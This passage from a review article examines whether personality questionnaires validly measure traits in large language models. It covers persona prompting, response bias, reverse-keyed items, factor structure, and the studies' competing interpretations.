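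Each check has a passing mark. For reliability, three coefficients, including Cronbach's alpha, must each reach 0.70. For convergent validity, a trait's scores on the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory must correlate at 0.60 or more. For discriminant validity, this correlation must exceed the correlations with the other traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, the IPIP-NEO scores must relate to the 11 outside scales at least as strongly as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness should go with less reported aggression, and higher openness with more reported creativity.

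The table gives selected results. "Other traits" is the average correlation, ignoring sign, between a trait on one test and different traits on the other.

| Model | Type | Cronbach's alpha across the five traits | Same trait | Other traits | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Tuned | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
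| Flan-PaLM 540B | Tuned | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Tuned | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Tuned | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tuned | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Tuned | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made most of the difference. The base version of Llama 2 70B got the same biographies as the chat version, yet its scores on the two personality tests were unrelated. Its reliability was also poor, even though the passing mark, an alpha of 0.70, is easy to reach. Each IPIP-NEO trait has 60 items, and with that many, alpha reaches 0.70 when the items correlate at only about 0.04 on average. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.97 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35.

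Among the tuned models, larger ones generally did better. The convergent correlation for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, rose from 0.69 at 8 billion parameters to 0.90 at 540 billion. GPT-4o also reached 0.90. Asking for three reliability coefficients was sensible because they can disagree. Base PaLM scored above 0.99 on McDonald's omega, which estimates how far a single factor accounts for the answers to a scale, but its alphas were so low that some were negative.

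The models did less well at keeping the traits distinct. The Big Five are only weakly related in people, but GPT-4o's score on one trait correlated at 0.42 on average with its scores on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.55 and failed the check. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini fall just above or just below the threshold, depending on whether one uses the paper's detailed results or its summary. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, describes one way this can happen. If post-training favours socially desirable answers, scores on items for different traits rise and fall together, which also raises alpha. Some of the models' high reliability may therefore have the same cause as the overlap between traits.

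The tuned models' scores on the outside scales mostly followed the expected pattern. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores, for example, correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. These scales are separate from the IPIP-NEO, but the model answered them too, under the same biographies, so they are no substitute for outside evidence such as a supervisor's rating of an employee.

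### Turning the traits up and down

Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to change the traits. They used 104 adjectives in opposing pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", building on a list by Lewis Goldberg. They added qualifiers to give each pair nine levels, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative". They combined each of the five traits, at each level, with each of the 50 biographies, for a total of 2,250 prompts.

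The scores followed the instructions closely. When the instructed level went from lowest to highest, Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 to 4.98, almost the whole scale, and GPT-4o's rose from 1.02 to 4.90. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the rank correlation between instructed level and score averaged at least 0.80. The scores of Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the smallest models, changed by less than a point on average.

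Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 540B's medians moved by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.7 when prompts set one trait at a time. Llama 2-Chat 70B's agreeableness went from 2.42 to 3.62, whereas it went from 1.37 to 4.41 when the prompt set only that trait.

A model that reads "I'm extremely talkative" and then rates a statement about talking a lot needs to do little more than recognise a paraphrase. To look for the traits in a different kind of text, the researchers gave the largest model of each family the same 2,250 descriptions and asked it to write Facebook status updates about work, family, free time and other topics. They then had the updates rated by Apply Magic Sauce, software trained to estimate personality from people's social media posts. Its ratings correlated with the models' IPIP-NEO scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research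 on people.

The comparison with people favors the models. The prompts assigned the models levels of extraversion across the full range from "extremely low" to "extremely high", whereas nobody had told the people how extraverted to be, and a wider range raises a correlation. The prompts for the test and the posts also used the same adjectives. Averaged over the four models, the instructed level correlated at about 0.95 with the test scores and 0.77 with the ratings of the posts. If the instruction were the only link between the test and the posts, the two should correlate at roughly 0.95 × 0.77, or 0.73. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from different subsets of the prompts, but it suggests that the instruction could account for most or all of the observed correlation of 0.67. The experiment shows that a model can carry an assigned character over from a questionnaire into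 other writing, but not whether scores predict anything about a model that has no assigned character.

### Whose differences the statistics describe

The main study faces a similar objection. One of its biographies describes someone with depression and anxiety who seldom goes out. Another describes someone who parties hard in Atlanta's clubs and never misses a music festival, and a third includes the line "People notice how organized I am." Many of the biographies are blander and mention only gardening or pizza. A model that follows its instructions should rate party-going low for the first person and high for the second on both the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory. The two tests will then agree, but only because the model followed the same biography on both.

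A simple equation makes the objection more precise. Suppose that a model's score on some trait, under biography $b$ and wording $w$, is

$$S_{b,w}=\mu+\beta_b+\gamma_w+\varepsilon_{b,w}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's own average, $\beta_b$ is the shift that comes from the biography, $\gamma_w$ is the shift that comes from the wording, and $\varepsilon_{b,w}$ is everything else. A correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average, so $\mu$ drops out. It drops out of alpha too. If every trait score were a full point higher, all the reliability and validity figures in the table would stay the same. Yet someone who calls GPT-4o an agreeable model is talking about $\mu$.

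For example, the Big Five Inventory and the IPIP-NEO ranked the profiles similarly but gave different results on whether the larger Flan-PaLM was more agreeable. From the smallest model to the largest, median agreeableness rose from 3.33 to 3.89 on the Big Five Inventory but hardly changed on the IPIP-NEO. To validate $\mu$, a researcher would need many models as respondents. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) therefore treat whether Big Five inventories capture differences between models as a separate question.

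Researchers can't simply leave the biographies out. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory. Without personas or some other artificial source of variety, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. Sühr and colleagues ask whether a model is one individual or a population from which each prompt draws a person. They also point out that it is unclear, even for humans, how assigning a persona affects a test's validity.

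When they did supply personas, the items did not sort into the five distinct groups that appear in human data. They conclude that the test lacks measurement invariance between people and models, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both. Each condition had 100 completed questionnaires, which is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

Serapio-García and colleagues got a somewhat better result from their own factor analysis. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected trait for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but fewer than 45% did for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which had passed most of the other checks. They treat these figures with great caution because their 1,250 profiles, which consist of 50 characters in 25 wordings each, do not vary randomly enough for factor analysis. This repetition also means the study has far fewer than 1,250 independent respondents.

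### A narrower claim

Defenders of the view have a good reply to part of this. The base models got the same biographies and produced mostly noise, so the biographies alone don't produce orderly data. A tuned model can turn a few lines about fishing and cheeseburgers into hundreds of consistent answers, and the questionnaires measure how well it does this. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that this ability draws on the same mechanisms as following instructions and understanding language, an explanation their critics could accept without changing their minds.

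The claim is also narrower than the phrase "a model's personality" suggests. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" and report valid measurements in the outputs of "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". On this reading, they measure a model together with its prompt, so the objection about biographies describes their method but doesn't refute it. The paper's title also became narrower, changing from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* to one about a framework. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Gregory Serapio-García calls whether models have a personality "a loaded question" and warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable but behave aggressively in real tasks.

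Elsewhere the study makes a broader claim, that test responses "accurately capture latent LLM personality levels", although the evidence for this comes from prompts that had set those levels. The narrower claim is easier to defend and still useful. Companies often give a chatbot a persona in its instructions, and a developer may want to know how a particular model comes across with that persona. But the developer would have to validate the test on prompts of that kind, and 50 biographies of truck drivers, guitar players and dog owners are a poor substitute for them.

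Lin generalizes this into a rule that stronger claims require stronger evidence. A researcher who uses a model to label texts must show that the labels are accurate and reliable. Describing the model itself in psychological terms requires evidence that the terms apply to it. Using it to simulate people requires evidence that it matches human data even when the format changes, and using it to explain human thinking requires evidence about its internal processes. Lin asks for five kinds of evidence for any psychological interpretation of a score, and the study by Serapio-García and colleagues provides some of them more fully than others.

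| Kind of evidence | Question for a personality test | What the 18-model study offers |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the trait? | Established inventories, whose items may also be in the training data |
| Response processes | Does the trait produce the answers? | A hypothesis about instruction-following |
| Internal structure | Do the items group as theory predicts? | High alphas in most tuned models, mixed factor analyses |
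| Relations to other variables | Do scores go with what they should? | Other questionnaires, and posts written in an assigned character |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the scores? | A discussion of persuasion and manipulation |

Evidence about response processes is the hardest to get. Lin uses a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. The shaping experiment comes closest to meeting this standard, because the researchers changed the prompt and the scores changed. However, the two sides dispute whether changing the prompt amounts to changing a trait.

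The definition also answers the argument that human tests work without examining what happens inside the people who take them. Psychologists can assume that people feel anxiety to some degree, and check only whether a test detects it. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but according to Lin, human anxiety presupposes a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established these in current models. A researcher who wants to measure a model's anxiety therefore has to show that the model has some form of it. Lin prefers to define new constructs for models and build tests for those. One example is a counterpart to conscientiousness that consists of systematically structured answers and sustained work towards a goal.

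## The view that scores mostly reflect the answer format

Lin uses a strict definition of validity, under which a test measures extraversion only if extraversion causes the answers. Some researchers argue that most of a model's answers are caused by features of the answer format, such as the letter in front of an option, its place in the list, or the direction of the scale. On this view, two models with different scores may differ only in how they respond to a rating scale.

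Consistent answers are not enough to refute this view, because a model that always picks the highest number will also give the same answers every time. Most of the argument is about finding tests where a trait and a response bias would produce different answers.

### Census questions and the letter A

The early evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who posted their study in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They compared 43 language models' answers to 25 census questions with those of about 3.2 million Americans in 2019. The models range from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and the newest are GPT-4 and Llama 3.

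To describe how evenly a set of answers is spread over $k$ options, they used normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{x}P(x)\ln P(x)$$

Normalized entropy is 1 when every option gets the same share and 0 when one option gets the entire share. A 95–5 split between two options scores about 0.29. Among people, entropy depends heavily on the question. The census question about sex divides them almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers "no" to the question about giving birth in the past 12 months. A base model's entropy was about the same for both questions, but it rose steadily with model size.

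The preference for the label "A" explains much of this. All the models had this preference, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on one label. Instruction tuning did not clearly weaken it. The researchers also shuffled the letters and positions separately for some of the base models, and found that the letter usually mattered more than being listed first. They suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", another common opening word, the small models switched to "I". Labels such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters, but the models then relied more on position.

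Once the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. An even split is arguably a sensible reply to "What is this person's sex?" when the prompt mentions no person, but a poor one to the question about childbirth. The researchers found the same pattern in opinion polls and World Values Survey items. Telling the models to answer as if they lived in an American household made little difference.

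These even splits can mislead anyone who compares models with groups of people. A model that answers every yes-or-no question 50–50 will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. Suppose one group splits 55–45 and another 90–10. On the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues, the model gets 0.95 with the first group and 0.60 with the second. It would also get 0.95 with a group that splits 45–55, even though that group's majority holds the opposite opinion from the first's.

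Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with lower-income people, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that they matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. In the same polls, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers among income, ideological and religious groups, and the poorly matched groups had the least evenly spread answers among age and marital-status groups. On questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls, the answers of the models Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were closer to an even split than to the answers of any of about 60 national populations.

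Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question than base models' did, so the content had some effect, but they were generally no closer to the census. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was nearer to the American public than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. The near-uniform answers are therefore a finding about base models up to 2024. However, any model with fairly even answers, whatever its date, will resemble divided groups for that reason alone.

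The researchers also had each model fill in the whole census questionnaire, with a summary of its earlier answers in each prompt so that it could stay consistent. A classifier could still tell these questionnaires from real ones with more than 90% accuracy for every model, including GPT-4.

### Separating a trait from a bias

Shuffling the options shows that format matters, but not how much of the difference between two models' personality scores comes from it. Meyer and colleagues estimated this in June 2026 for 56 instruction-tuned models. They used 29 instruments: the five trait scales of the 300-item IPIP-NEO and 24 measures of willingness to take risks, based on either questionnaires or choices between gambles. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people who took the IPIP-NEO and 1,507 who took the risk instruments.

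Their measurement model treats the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as a sum of a few parts:

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so only the trait term changes sign between them. Averaged over many items, the noise disappears and leaves

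$$\bar R_f=\theta+b,\qquad \bar R_r=2m-\theta+b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for $\theta$ and $b$ gives the earlier formulas for trait and bias.

If a model averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, the formulas give it a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5. Someone who used only the forward-keyed items would report a neuroticism score of 4.0. Someone who used only the reverse-keyed items would subtract their average from 6 and report 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. The two scores differ by 1.0, and this difference is always twice the bias.

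The researchers then compared respondents. If people differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages will rise together. With enough items for the noise to average out, the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}$$

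where $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of trait and bias across respondents. Rearranging gives bias a share of $(1+\rho)/2$ in the systematic differences between respondents.

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without those that never varied their answer | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
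| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the differences between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of those between people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

Five of the 56 models gave the same number to all 300 items, which on a nearly balanced test puts every trait score near the midpoint. Excluding these models lowers the correlations but does not change their signs. The correlations also moved by less than 0.1 when Meyer and colleagues kept only reverse-keyed items without a negation, so the models are not simply misreading the word "not", which is common in reverse-keyed items.

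The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, not of the answers. Like the correlations of Serapio-García and colleagues, it doesn't reflect a level that all respondents share, so the models could all be agreeable and still differ only in bias. The researchers' trait estimates partly answer this objection, since they cluster near the midpoint on all five traits. But most of the models in the panel are small and open, and a shared tendency could be stronger in the large assistants that most people use.

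### How a biased respondent looks reliable

How much a response bias inflates Cronbach's alpha depends on the keying. After reverse scoring, two items with the same key agree because of both the trait and the bias, while for two items with opposite keys the bias works against agreement. If a proportion $p$ of the items in a long test is reverse-keyed, it follows from the measurement model that the average covariance between two items is about

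$$\sigma_\theta^2+(1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

With $p=0$, all of the bias counts as agreement, while at $p=0.5$ the bias cancels out, leaving only the trait. In a short balanced test the bias term is slightly negative, because each item is paired with more items of the opposite key than of its own, so alpha can fall below zero.

The data fit this view closely. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95 for models and only −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally call good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the models' agreement fell to about zero, and one choice task had an alpha of −0.52. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on one-sided instruments and far more consistent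 on balanced ones, as one would expect of respondents who have the trait.

Tests that asked models to choose between gambles had the same problem as questionnaires. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to pick B whatever the option says will look risk-seeking. Researchers can distinguish the two tendencies only if the riskier gamble is sometimes option A.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten conditions, varying whether earlier items stayed in the conversation, whether answers were generated or read from the model's probabilities, and whether the scale was in its usual or reversed order. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 and was about the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Reversing the scale for every item does not affect the correlation, because the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items keep the same relation to each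 other. The researchers suggest reversing it for only half the items, which might separate bias from trait without rewriting any items, but they have not tried this.

These results are compatible with the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, where large tuned models had alphas above 0.9 on the same 300-item test. Response bias cannot explain those alphas, because the test is nearly balanced. They can be explained by the biographies, which gave the model different characters to play. A tuned model distinguishes assigned characters well enough to give orderly scores on a balanced test, whereas models without an assigned character differ from each other mostly in bias. The negative alphas of some base models in the earlier study also look like what a balanced test produces when the answers depend mostly on format.

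### Newer models and the direction of the bias

Size alone hardly reduces the bias. Among the 46 open models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the strength of the bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which the researchers queried in April and May 2026, were less biased. They include three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, and models from Google, Alibaba and xAI. Their median bias equalled the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

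That comparison slightly favors the models, because a single person's answers contain slips and moods that look like bias, whereas a model that always takes its most probable answer has no such noise. On the researchers' index of average bias across instruments, the average human profile, in which individual slips cancel out, scores 0.09. Proprietary models average 0.23 and open ones 0.48. The proprietary models, which were the most capable in the study, therefore had about half the bias of the open ones, and the headline figure of 81–90% should not be applied to them. Ten models are also too few to say how much of the difference among proprietary models is bias.

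Nobody has explained where the bias comes from. An obvious guess is that post-training makes models agree with whatever they read. Sühr and colleagues found some support for this in an early test, which gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five test and compared their answers with those of about a million people. All three models leaned towards agreement. Their index of this tendency, which equals twice the bias $b$ defined above, was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, higher than for nearly all the people. GPT-4's index was 0.6, higher than for 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

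Across 56 models, Meyer and colleagues found some biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the pattern no longer looks like acquiescence. Other formats give equally mixed results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used yes-or-no questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings to "yes" in some models and to "no" in others, including current models trained to reason.

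The two-sided pattern makes a single cause such as flattery unlikely. It does not rule out post-training, because Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, and different companies' training might push models in different directions. They also found that each model's bias is fairly stable in size and direction within one kind of instrument. In that sense, the way a model uses a rating scale is a lasting property of the model, though it is not extraversion.

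### Missing factors

The way items group together is a second line of evidence. In the persona experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the items did not form the five groups found in humans, and the results show that high reliability does not guarantee this grouping. Llama 2 had alphas of 0.85 to 0.94 for the traits of the second Big Five Inventory, but the five-factor model fitted the same answers very poorly. Its fit index was about 0.3, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. The fit index for GPT-4 was 0.53 to 0.58.

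The figure for people was also below 0.95, at 0.71 on a different Big Five test. The comparison is more informative when the statistical model includes a factor for acquiescence. Human answers to the Inventory then fit acceptably or nearly so, but the calculation did not converge on a solution for the language models.

In a later example from the same group, GPT-4 answered the Inventory 100 times without a persona. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should depend on openness. Its loading on that factor was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that openness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and about 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers varied so little that the researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items, on which it gave the same answer every time.

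In July 2026, Zierahn and colleagues reported on 244 models from 49 families, far more than in any study described so far. Using many models let them avoid artificial variety. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they amounted to one trait. The researchers also judged that the original wordings of the items did not make sense for a model, though items adapted for language models could.

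These results support the claim that the Big Five are the wrong description, but only partly support the answer-format view. Bias largely cancels out of the final score on a balanced test, so models that differ mainly in bias should indeed get similar scores. The merging of four traits is harder to attribute to format. Comparisons of base and tuned models in the same study point instead to the cause Lin suggested, since post-training shifted the scores towards socially desirable answers, which balanced keying would not prevent.

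Some researchers think that factor structure is too strict a standard. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that human groups often fail tests of measurement invariance too, and dismisses such tests of models as "both trivial and irrelevant". *GYROval* (2026) gives an example from the values literature. Welzel's index of emancipative values, built from World Values Survey items, does not work the same way in all countries, and Welzel rejects the demand that it should. This is a fair objection to treating a failed invariance test as proof that models have no personality. It is much weaker against the forward–reverse correlations, which have opposite signs in models and people.

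Models can also produce human-like factors when researchers set them up to do so. In *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), researchers gave small models trait values that were correlated as they are in people, then had them answer items they had not been trained on. On a measure where 1 means identical factor loadings, the similarity to people was about 0.85, compared with 0.99 between two halves of a human sample. So language models are not inherently unable to produce human-like factors. But these models were simulating people, and part of the human-like structure came from the trait values they were given.

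### How far the evidence reaches

The strongest numbers for this view come from Meyer and colleagues, who treat each model as one respondent in its default state, with no persona, because they consider this closest to how people use a deployed model. That choice is reasonable for comparing products, but it leaves open whether the same model would give trait-driven answers when playing a role. The high alphas reported by Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that some models do.

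They also used greedy decoding, which exaggerates slight preferences. Their check using probabilities directly makes it unlikely that greedy decoding created the pattern, but they could run that check only on open models. They did not repeat the study with random sampling, which they expect would change little.

Coverage is a larger problem. Most of the models tested are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the proprietary ones showed clearly less bias. The instruments cover personality and risk, and bias was stronger on risk (0.51 on the index, against 0.30 for personality). The researchers suggest that training data may contain more personality tests than gambling tasks. If so, familiarity could explain part of the models' better performance on personality items. Questions about religion or politics might give another figure, but most World Values Survey questions lack the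 reverse-keyed counterparts that the calculation needs.

Finally, the measurement model has no term for a tendency to choose the ends or the middle of the scale. Some of the clustering at the midpoint may therefore come from models answering 3 when an item such as "Love large parties" does not seem to apply to them.

### Differences that response bias does not explain

If format explained everything, models would stop differing once a researcher removed each model's general leaning. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Machine individuality* with a very different task. Wulff also co-wrote the 56-model study with two others, so the two studies don't come from opposing groups, and both use the same idea of splitting an answer into parts.

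Ten open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, rated words on 14 scales, for example how exciting, how concrete, or how masculine or feminine a word is. The full list has 107,083 words. Each model rated each word five times with random sampling, which came to 74.9 million usable ratings. The researchers described the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ in repetition $r$ as

$$y_{ijr}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijr}$$

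The term $\tau_i$ is the part of a word's rating that all the models share, and $\beta_j$ is a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The noise term $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ is variation between repetitions, and $\iota_{ij}$ is the remaining part, specific to that model and word. If a model rates most words half a point higher than the others do, that goes into $\beta_j$. If it rates "thunder" as unusually exciting and "carnival" as unusually dull, that goes into $\iota_{ij}$. An ordinary trait score averages over the items, so it cannot separate $\beta_j$ from $\iota_{ij}$.

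These word-by-word differences accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. Agreement between the models accounted for 32.1%. In simulated data without individual differences, the method never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to them, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The models' differences on one scale were also related to their differences on the others. The researchers predicted a model's peculiarities on each scale from its peculiarities on the other 13. For every model, its own data explained more than the other models' data did, by a factor of 1.74 to 3.43 on average. With the raw ratings, which still included consensus and bias, the factor was only 1.16 to 1.49. Removing the response bias made the models easier to tell apart, but it should have made them harder to tell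 apart if the scores reflected only the answer format.

A sceptic could answer that the equation removes only one kind of bias. If one model uses the whole scale from 1 to 9 and another stays between 4 and 6, their ratings will differ a lot for extreme words and little for neutral ones, which will look like individual opinions about words. Some of the 16.9% may well come from this. But a model that merely stretches the scale is only exaggerating the consensus, so another model's data should predict its ratings about as well as its own data do, which is hard to reconcile with the factors of 1.74 and above.

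So models differ in stable ways even after a general leaning is removed. These differences may not amount to personality, though. They concern single words without context, and they might come from the texts a company happened to include in its training data. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict a model's behavior. The study refutes the strongest form of the format view, that there is nothing to find, but it does not refute the claim about human questionnaires.

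### Tests made for models

If language models have values or personalities that human questionnaires measure poorly, the natural remedy is a different test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue for one in *Position*, where they compare giving a model a personality test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Similarly, they argue, a personality test always returns a score, but the score has its usual meaning only for the population on which psychologists calibrated the test.

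They also object that many studies are unlikely to produce a negative result. Average human scores on the Big Five lie between about 2.9 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, and a model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced test scores close to that range. A researcher who then reports a "human-like" profile has not ruled out constant answering as the explanation. If the score falls outside the range, the researcher can say that the model has an unusual personality. Since either result can be taken as evidence of a personality, these studies don't test whether the model has one.

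Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from the ways models vary, define traits that describe that variation, and check that the traits predict behaviour. Language models have one advantage over people as subjects, because an experimenter can change the training data or the order of the options and ask exactly the same respondent again. They also pose problems that human psychology does not have. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from the same few. Nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be, or how long a test calibrated on this year's models would stay valid.

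Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They list six features that psychologists expect of a trait, including stability over time, consistency across situations and an influence on behaviour, and judge that models fully meet none of them for the Big Five. They propose candidate traits that might meet them better, such as how strictly a model follows instructions.

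In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a short Big Five test gave no interpretable factors for conversational agents, while a questionnaire designed for them did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports five stable factors, including verbosity and guardedness, from items written for models, with alphas above 0.93. But when the items asked about the same qualities through short scenarios instead of direct questions, the ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one, with an average correlation of −0.07. Replacing "Love large parties" with something a model could plausibly do makes the items more sensible, but it does not by itself stop the ranking from depending on the format.

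## The view that answers repeat a trained self-description

When a company turns a base model into an assistant, it trains the model on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. The assistant also learns how to talk about itself, including how to reply when a user asks whether it gets anxious or enjoys its work. Some researchers think that a model's questionnaire answers mostly repeat this learned self-description. The answers would then be stable, because training ends before the test, and they would differ between models, because companies train their models differently. But they would reflect what a model learned to say about itself, which may not match how it behaves otherwise.

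There is good evidence that models' answers are stable. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a 2026 review, reports that the most robust finding in the studies it covers is that models give reproducible patterns of answers, which differ from model to model. But stable answers fit the personality and answer-format views equally well. The statements models disagree about and the ways post-training changes their answers are more informative.

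### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinocchio Dimension*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires totalling 1,411 items on subjects such as personality, anxiety, empathy, inner speech and moral views. They didn't assume human traits would describe the models, so they used factor analysis to reduce each questionnaire to one score per model, and then looked for the combination of the 45 scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and the next explained 12.0%.

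These percentages are for the 45 summary scores, which leave out much of the noise in single answers. When the group later reanalysed 1,308 of the items directly, the leading component explained 19%.

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience, and call it the Pinocchio Axis. They do not claim that high-scoring models feel anything. The label is a reasonable summary of a rather mixed set of items. High-scoring models tended to agree with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming", but one of the items most closely tied to the component is about seldom changing one's mind, which has little to do with inner experience. Across all items, the meaning of the words predicted only about 6% of the variation in how closely an item followed the component.

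A model's position on the axis depends little on which company made it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were nearly 12 units apart on an axis where all 50 models spanned about 19, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as far apart. The researchers suspected that differences in post-training caused these gaps, but the study did not measure any model before and after post-training.

### Why models agree when they imitate a person

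The researchers also had the models answer every item as a typical human would, and the models then disagreed much less. For each item they calculated the ratio

$$\pi_i=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{neutral},i}}{\sigma^2_{\text{human},i}}$$

where the numerator is the variance of the models' answers under a neutral prompt and the denominator is the variance when they imitate a person. Suppose four models answer an item about inner speech with 1, 1, 5 and 5 under the neutral prompt, and with 3, 4, 4 and 5 when imitating a person. The variances are 5.33 and 0.67, so the ratio is 8.

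The likely reason is that all the models learned from similar text how people usually describe themselves, and they can use this when the prompt asks for a typical person's answers. Without that instruction, each model gives its own default answers, which in some cases deny an inner life. A model that rejects "My heart pounds or races" under the neutral prompt but accepts it for a typical person has evidently learned how people answer that item.

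Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge a more mundane possible explanation, that an instruction to answer like an average person should make answers more uniform on any subject, including those unrelated to experience. As their own interpretation predicts, items with high ratios also lost more of their connection to the questionnaire's main factor when models imitated a person, but the correlation was only −0.22.

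The neutral prompt also doesn't specify whether the model should answer as an AI system or as a person. It states that the model is completing a psychometric questionnaire and must reply with a number. Part of the difference between models may come from how they interpret this prompt. One model may answer as an assistant that has no heartbeat, and another as a person, for whom the questionnaire was written.

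### Two scales for self-description

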